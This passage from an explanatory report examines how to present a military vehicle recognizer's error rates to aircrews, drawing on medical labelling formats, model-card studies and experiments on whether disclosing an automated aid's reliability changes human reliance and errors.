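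By this definition, the fourth entry doesn't use natural frequencies, although it appears to. Its columns give results for 100 launchers and 100 lorries, and no road has equal numbers of each. A reader who compared the 70 launchers and 10 lorries labelled as launchers in snow from an oblique angle would conclude that 70 of 80 labels, or 88%, were correct. The real figure is 58% with five lorries per launcher and 12% with 50. A natural-frequency version would use the numbers of vehicles on a road: "Among 10 launchers and 500 lorries, the recognizer labels 7 launchers and 50 lorries as launchers." Readers can see from this that 50 of the 57 labels are wrong.

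### Civilian formats

Medicine has several formats for reporting performance that varies with conditions. One is the drug facts box, a one-page table of a drug's benefits and harms in numbers. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* gives the example of a box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The box shows that patients in the two main trials did not do meaningfully better than patients on a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning, and it gives rates for serious harms such as brain swelling. The article reports that, in randomized trials, people who received a box understood more and made better-informed choices than people who received standard drug information.

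Those trials don't show that the table itself caused the improvement. *Risk communication in tables versus text* points out that most of them compared a fact box with material that had different contents, such as long official leaflets. The improvement may therefore come as much from the choice of facts as from the table. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* describes a German guideline whose writers found only two eligible randomized trials of fact boxes, both small. Both had favourable results, but the writers did not consider them enough for a clear recommendation.

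*Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone*, a 2025 trial, supports that view. In it, 311 women each read one of three descriptions of an abortion drug: the official American text, a vendor's text, or one the researchers had written around the facts needed for a decision. The researchers' version scored 6.34 on comprehension, against 5.40 for the official text, but readers rated the two almost equally readable. A tactics officer testing a draft entry therefore has to ask pilots whether they would rely on the recognizer when there are 50 lorries for every launcher, not just whether the entry is clear.

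Medical software is a closer parallel to a recognizer than a drug is, because it also classifies things and makes errors that depend on the case. In January 2025 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, published draft guidance on AI devices. It recommends that labelling include performance figures with confidence intervals, results for important groups of patients and types of equipment, and results at each threshold a user can choose. It also covers limitations that are not severe enough for a "warning" or "precaution" but that users still need to know about, such as when a rare form of a disease appeared in only a few of the training cases. A military manual would state this as an ordinary limitation, without a graded label, and most of a recognizer's error rates are probably best stated the same way.

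The guidance includes an invented heart-screening program that detects 84% of patients with a disease and wrongly flags 17% of those without it. If 20% of patients have the disease, the program correctly flags 168 of every 1,000 screened and wrongly flags 136, so about 55% of its positive results are correct. These counts are true natural frequencies, and a crew could use the same layout, but they apply only where 20% of patients have the disease. In a clinic where 2% have it, the program would correctly flag about 17 per 1,000 screened and wrongly flag about 167, so only about 9% of its positive results would be correct. A doctor there who relied on the printed 55% would make the same mistake as the crew on the busy road.

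The FDA's draft is not binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency made finishing it a priority for the coming fiscal year. But American law already has binding rules for some types of device. *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* (eCFR), published in June 2026, covers software that measures features in medical scans and that its maker plans to modify. The labelling must include current test results with confidence intervals, situations in which the device may fail, a version history, and how users will learn of changes. A similar rule for recognizers would require almost everything in the fourth entry and its note, and would make someone responsible for telling the squadron about version 2.

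The European Union's AI Act is broader and less exact. It doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover a launcher recognizer. For civilian systems that the act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must give the expected level of accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. A supplier could arguably satisfy that wording by writing "Accuracy 95%. Snow and steep viewing angles may reduce it", without saying by how much.

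The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* suggests separating instructions that stay stable for a long time, such as those on the system's purpose and maintenance, from information about the particular trained model, such as its accuracy. A tactics officer could divide a recognizer entry the same way, putting the order to check vehicles by eye in the manual and the error rates on a sheet that the program manager replaces for each new version.

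The formats compare as follows:

| Format | Separate results for different conditions? | Information about versions? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | Yes, for groups of patients, sites and equipment | Yes, in its example model card | No |
| US rule for scan-measuring software | Yes, for factors that affect performance | Yes, a full history | Yes |
| Article 13 | Must list the circumstances, though not clearly a result for each | Software updates, under maintenance | Yes, but not for military systems |

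### Whether developers fill the formats in

A format helps only if someone fills it in, and civilian developers often leave model cards incomplete. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,111 cards. About 74% had a completed section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. Developers of top models did better, completing the limitations section on 39% of cards. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) checked a smaller set by hand and found that about 74% of cards had no information on evaluation.

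*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) gives a more favourable picture, with over 90% of its 100 cards including evaluation measures. The difference probably comes largely from which cards each team chose. Even in this sample, developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth, which is also the weakness of the warning in words.

These developers were mostly volunteers, and no one checked their work. The Pentagon's model cards are compulsory and testers review them, so they are presumably more complete, but there is no public count to confirm this. The civilian figures suggest that a busy program office would neglect the rows on how a model performs in particular conditions. Completing a row for snow requires a snowy test range, while the training section takes an hour to write because developers already know how they trained the model.

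### Objections to printing the numbers

The fourth entry is the longest, and a manual for an aircraft with a dozen sensors could end up with pages of such tables, which readers would skim. But the entry is only four rows and a note, and the writer could shorten it by combining conditions that lead to the same decision. The two snow rows could become "Snow: do not rely on the recognizer unless launchers outnumber lorries by three to one." This would forbid relying on the recognizer in a few acceptable cases from the oblique angle, but most crews would lose little, since they will seldom search a road with so many launchers.

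Secrecy is a better reason to leave the table out of some documents than to not write it at all. An enemy who read any of the four entries would learn to move launchers in snow. An enemy who read the table would also learn that the recognizer misses 65 of 100 launchers from a steep angle, and how many lorries it would take to hide the rest among false calls. A service could keep the flat limitation in the widely distributed manual and put the figures in a classified supplement. But crews without access to the supplement would then have only the flat limitation, which fails on a busy road in clear weather. Adding the five-lorry limit to it would fix that while revealing less than the full table.

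Some writers object that numbers create false precision. A rate of "25 of 100 lorries" suggests that testers saw 100 lorries, when they may have seen only 20, in which case the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Printing the actual result, "5 of 20 lorries", along with that range avoids the problem. The phrase "may misidentify" hides the small sample just as much as the inflated count does.

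Imprecision also matters much more in some rows than in others. In snow from a steep angle, the recognizer fails the 80% test in both traffic mixes across that whole range. On clear ground from a steep angle, it passes with 81%, but a false-call rate of 5% instead of 4% would lower this to 77%. Testers would need about 1,500 lorries to measure a 4% rate to within one point. A writer without that many should keep the number and mark the case as doubtful.

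Intelligence analysts once raised the same objection. Wintle and colleagues describe an eight-year trial in a Canadian intelligence unit, where a manager named Barnes had analysts include numbers in their forecasts, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first, partly because the numbers might look scientifically calculated. Barnes reported that they got used to the practice and that the numbers drew more attention to their judgments. There is a stronger case for printing a recognizer's error rates as numbers, because they are measured.

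The most practical objection is time pressure, because crews can use a table in planning but hardly in flight. In the mifepristone trial, people who finished the survey quickly also understood the rewritten text better, but they were at a screen and not under fire. Before takeoff, a staff officer could take the row for the forecast weather and planned angle, add an estimate of the traffic, and give the crew one line: "Snow, oblique view, about 50 lorries per launcher. Expect 1 label in 8 to be a launcher." If the crew then find the road nearly empty, they will know the estimate was wrong and in which direction, which they could not work out from "may misidentify civilian vehicles in snow".

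## Do people use a recognizer better when they are told its error rates?

People often change how much they rely on an imperfect aid when they are told how reliable it is, but the evidence that they make fewer errors is much weaker. A pilot who reads "Expect 1 label in 8 to be a launcher" before takeoff knows how far to trust the recognizer but may still follow its labels out of habit. A pilot who stops following them may make just as many mistakes working alone. Experiments therefore have to measure separately whether people know the error rate, whether they adjust their reliance to it, and whether they make fewer errors overall.

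An invented example shows that learning a recognizer's error rate can lead a crew to make fewer errors or more. In snow, from an oblique angle and with five lorries per launcher, 58 of every 100 vehicles that the recognizer labels as launchers are launchers and 42 are lorries. A crew that attacked all 100 would make 42 errors. Suppose the crew learn the 58% figure, stop relying on the labels and judge each vehicle by eye. If they judge 70% of the vehicles correctly through the snow, they attack about 13 lorries and let about 17 launchers go, for a total of 30 errors. If they judge only 55% correctly, they attack about 19 lorries and let about 26 launchers go, for a total of 45, which is more than if they had attacked every vehicle.

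The crew knew the same figure and reacted to it the same way in both cases, but in one case the total went up. A dead driver and an escaped launcher count equally in that total. A commander who thought the driver's death far worse would still prefer 19 wrongful attacks to 42.

### Telling people how reliable an aid is

Most of the military experiments study electronic aids that identify friendly soldiers, not learned recognizers. One such aid works like the identification friend or foe (IFF) system used for aircraft. A laser on a soldier's rifle queries a transponder on a friend's helmet, which replies. As with aircraft, a target that does not reply is not necessarily an enemy. The share of non-replying targets that are enemies corresponds roughly to the share of a recognizer's identifications that are correct.

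Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested whether people use a simulated version of this aid better when they know its reliability. The work was part of a Canadian defence research project, and the project's closing report, *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), summarizes the results. Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability themselves. When told the true figure, they trusted and relied on the aid to an appropriate degree.

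Reliance is harder to measure than it sounds. Someone who agrees with an aid 80% of the time may be following it, or may just have good eyesight. The Canadian researchers got around this by comparing how readily people fired with how readily they should have fired. In signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, the best rule is to fire only if what you see is at least β times as likely with an enemy as with a friend, where

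β = (share of friends ÷ share of enemies) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy).

If 80% of silent targets are enemies and shooting a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy, β is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and the shooter should fire even at a target that looks somewhat more like a friend. If only 60% are enemies, β rises to about 0.67, and the shooter should demand stronger evidence. If shooting a friend is ten times worse than sparing an enemy, the two values become 2.5 and 6.7. A shooter who learns that the share of enemies has dropped from 80% to 60% but still fires on the same evidence hasn't adjusted to the new figure.

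The project also found that people who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were not highly correlated. Bryant concludes that telling participants how reliable the aid was helped them judge how much to trust and rely on it, but does not claim that the informed participants shot fewer friendly targets.

Hollands, one of the three researchers, reported something similar with an automatic target detector. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes the work, in which soldiers learned the detector's reliability and bias before the task. A biased detector highlights one kind of person more readily than another. For example, if it highlights 80% of enemies and 40% of friends, and the two are equally common, two out of three highlighted people are enemies. A soldier who knows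 this has a reason to lean towards judging a highlighted person to be an enemy.

According to Hollands, participants who knew the detector's bias adjusted their reliance on it and were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. This adjustment would be right on average in the example above, but it would also make soldiers more likely to shoot friends the detector highlighted. Hollands also reported that soldiers found targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias, but that benefit came from having the detector, not from knowing its faults.

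The clearest case of disclosure failing comes from the same Canadian agency. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) had 24 volunteers play an infantry soldier guarding a checkpoint in a modified computer game. Figures appeared one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot enemies and spare friends. They could call up a map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. In two of the four blocks of trials, the dots were 10 seconds out of date, but the researchers told the volunteers about the delay before only one of those two blocks.

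The volunteers shot more than 90% of the enemies in every block. They shot far more friends when the dots were late, whether or not they knew about the delay. Judging from the report's significance tests, the delay raised the share of friends shot by more than 15 percentage points. The warned and unwarned blocks differed by about 1 point, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. So the warning may have prevented some of the extra shootings, but it can't have prevented all of them.

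Every volunteer did the unwarned block first, so some had probably noticed the delay before the researchers told them about it. This would hide part of the benefit of a warning, but a warning should still have helped those who hadn't noticed.

More likely, the volunteers couldn't do much with the information. A friend walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in 10 seconds, and one glance at the map doesn't show which way. A shooter who sees a figure 15 metres from the nearest dot knows that it could be a friend, but still has to decide from its uniform and weapon. A warning that a recognizer's "labels may be wrong" leaves a crew in much the same position.

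In Kogler's (2003) *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 American military police soldiers went through live-fire scenarios wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Their rifles carried an identification system that was either 100% or 60% reliable, and its reliability affected how many friendly targets they engaged. Because Kogler varied the equipment, the result is evidence that a faulty aid can do harm, but it doesn't measure how much of that harm a warning can prevent.

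Explaining why an aid makes mistakes may even be counterproductive. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) reported three studies in which students at Cameron University looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with help from an automated aid. The students initially assumed the aid was reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a good aid unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased their trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted.

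This is awkward for manual writers, because a reason normally helps a reader judge when a limit applies. A crew that reads "the recognizer misses launchers under netting because netting breaks up their outline" could excuse its errors and follow it more than they should. Printing the miss rate beside the reason might prevent that, since the crew would also see how often the recognizer misses these launchers.

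### Telling people where an aid fails

An overall error rate doesn't help a crew decide which labels to doubt. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested a more specific kind of disclosure on 225 online workers. Each worker did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, naming what a satellite image showed, or identifying birds. A third worked alone, a third saw an AI's answer beside each item, and a third saw the answer plus a short description of the AI's weakness whenever an item belonged to a type the AI handled badly.

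The AI was simulated, and its mistakes were planned. Of each worker's 30 items, 20 were ordinary, and the AI got 19 of them right. The other 10 came from two difficult types, such as two similar species of woodpecker, and the AI got 3 of them right. The description beside a difficult item gave the AI's accuracy on that type, for example "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

Everyone who had the AI also read beforehand that it was 90% accurate, so the experiment tests whether descriptions of particular failures add anything to an overall figure. This is similar to the choice between a flat statement in a manual and a table with a row for each set of conditions. The AI was right on 73% of the items the workers saw, so the 90% figure was too high for those items. A figure measured on one road can likewise be wrong for another.

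| Task | AI with descriptions, compared with no AI | AI with descriptions, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 6 to 22 points more accurate | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Birds | 0 to 16 points more accurate | No significant difference overall, but better on the woodpeckers |

The more impressive results in the middle column combine the benefit of the AI with that of the descriptions. The right-hand column isolates the effect of the descriptions, and its only clear gain is on one of the six difficult types. With about 25 people in each group, the margins of error were around 8 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points.

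The woodpecker task is a good example of disclosure working. People could tell the two species apart fairly well on their own. Those who had the AI without descriptions accepted its mistakes and did worse than people with no AI. The descriptions brought accuracy back up, because these people could already do the task and only needed to know when to stop following the AI.

With the reviews, people had the same kind of warning but didn't benefit from it. Without the AI they were right only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing, so when they distrusted its answer they had little else to go on. They could still have used the descriptions by reversing the AI's answers where it was usually wrong. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Reversing the AI on all ten difficult reviews would have given seven correct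 answers instead of three, and someone who also followed it on the rest would have scored 87% overall. The workers averaged less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

So people can know an error rate and have an easy way to use it, yet still not use it. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the review descriptions weren't actionable enough and left people unsure whether to override the AI. A tactics writer could avoid this by printing the action beside the number: "In snow from a steep angle, the recognizer labels 25 of 100 lorries as launchers. Search by eye and ignore the labels."

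In the satellite task, people were already about 90% accurate without help, so there was little left for an AI or a description to improve. Similarly, a crew may gain most from the recognizer, and from knowing its limits, when they can't see the road clearly.

People also needed practice to use the descriptions. In the review task, people with descriptions began at about the same accuracy as people with the AI alone, then improved by about 0.6 percentage points per item, or roughly 18 points over the 30 items. The bird group improved at half that rate. If pilots learn the same way, they will gain less from reading a table once than from using it in a few simulator sessions.

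Cabrera and colleagues argue that the descriptions also helped by making people rely more on the AI for items that had no description. The evidence is fairly thin, because people with the AI alone also did better on ordinary items than people without it. If the effect is real, it matters a good deal for manuals. The extra reliance was justified in the experiment, because the AI was 95% accurate on items with no description, but a condition with no entry in a manual may be one that nobody has tested. Crews who have read warnings about snow and netting could take the lack of a warning about sleet to mean that the recognizer works well in it, which is a strong argument for listing the untested conditions by name.

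All these descriptions depend on developers knowing where the AI fails. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues have developed methods to find these failures automatically. One looks for clusters of similar cases around an AI's mistakes and teaches people with examples from each cluster. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), they had a language model describe such clusters in words and taught people the resulting rules before the task started. They report that in tests on object detection and question answering, this can make people and an AI more accurate together. Rules taught in advance are closer to a manual than sentences shown beside each item, though people in these tests used the rules soon after learning them.

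### Before the task or on the display

Crews can read about a recognizer's limits in a manual before the mission or see them on a display when making a decision. The Canadian project also tested the display approach. In an experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, the display showed how reliable the identification aid's answer was. One version used a graphic that became dimmer and more degraded as reliability fell, and people using it became better at telling friends from enemies. People also relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both reliability and identity than when the display showed them separately.

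This is one of the few results that bear on errors as well as reliance. But the researchers compared one display with another, so the result is evidence about how to draw the symbol and doesn't show whether a symbol works better than a briefing.

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) had 41 participants look for targets with advice from an automated aid. The aid had a fixed description, either "expert" or "novice", and a changing confidence level of 25%, 50% or 75%. People were more willing to follow an expert aid with high confidence. This again measures reliance, which reduces errors only if the confidence figure is accurate. People who responded this way to the Air Force's overconfident experimental recognizer would have accepted most of its mistakes.

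These experiments compared telling people about reliability with not telling them, with mixed results, and compared different ways of showing reliability on a screen. None gave one group a figure before the task and another group the same figure on the display, so they don't directly show whether a display works better than a manual or the reverse.

There are reasonable arguments both for showing error rates on a display in flight and for giving them to the crew beforehand. The crew don't have to remember a figure on a display, and software can update it when the weather or the software version changes. But this works only if the aircraft can detect the conditions that affect the error rate, and a sensor that can't recognize a launcher under netting may not recognize the netting either. A display also comes too late for some decisions. If a crew planned for 20 lorries to be labelled as launchers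 and learn when they are already over the road that it will be 30, they can't go back and load more fuel.

Researchers could answer this question by dividing crews into four groups. One would read the error rates a month before a simulated search, another would see them on the display, a third would get both, and a fourth neither. The wording and figures would have to be identical. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* proposes a method for part of this experiment, testing how commanders' decisions change when a military map display shows the uncertainty of an aided target recognizer.

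Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If crews without the figures sent aircraft to the wrong vehicle 20% of the time, and the figures halved that, researchers would need about 200 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196.

Each crew could make several decisions, but these would provide less evidence than the same number from different crews, because a careful crew tends to be careful every time.

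### From volunteers to crews

Only some of these experiments included soldiers. Cabrera and colleagues paid online workers $2 for about 15 minutes, with no bonus for correct answers. The volunteers in the map experiment were agency employees and students. Trained crews should be better at recognizing vehicles by eye. The woodpecker result suggests that disclosure would therefore help them more, because their own judgment is a good alternative to the recognizer's answer.

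The stakes were also artificial. In pilot studies for the map experiment, volunteers worried so much about shooting friends that they became overly cautious. Bryant and Smith therefore told the volunteers in the experiment that the enemy was planning to attack an orphanage and that stopping every attacker was crucial. A different story would presumably have changed how many friends they shot, so the experiment's error rates are a poor guide to those in battle. The comparison between the blocks is more useful, because every block used the same story.

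Real crews also arrive with expectations. Bryant describes another Canadian experiment, in which 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village. When their instructions mentioned a general threat, they reported more hostile contacts and were slightly more likely to mistake a friendly or neutral person for an enemy. A pilot who has just heard that launchers are active nearby may give less weight to a printed false-call rate.

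Enemies were far more common in the laboratory than launchers usually are on a road. In the map experiment, each friend had a matching enemy who walked the same path, so about half of the figures were enemies. On a road with 50 lorries per launcher, fewer than 2% of the vehicles are targets. No experiment described here tested whether people keep adjusting to an error rate when targets are that rare.

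Other differences suggest that laboratory experiments may understate the value of disclosure. In the AI experiment, people who were given no descriptions still noticed many of the AI's weak points, because it got seven of the ten difficult items wrong and those items came up within a few minutes. Crews have less chance to discover a recognizer's limits themselves, so they have more to gain from being told.

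Newer research is beginning to cover current equipment. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) studies trust among people who control uncrewed combat aircraft with the help of automated recommendations. Trust is easy to ask about but a poor substitute for the other outcomes. In one of the Canadian experiments, how people activated the aid and the form of its answer affected how much they trusted it, but generally not how much they relied on it. In the AI experiment, the descriptions helped people with the woodpeckers but did not change their trust ratings.

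The largest difference between these experiments and a pilot's use of a manual may be the delay between learning a limit and needing it. The volunteers in the map experiment heard about the late dots just before a short block of trials, and the online workers had each description on the screen as they answered. A pilot may read the page on snow in June and not search a snowy road until January.
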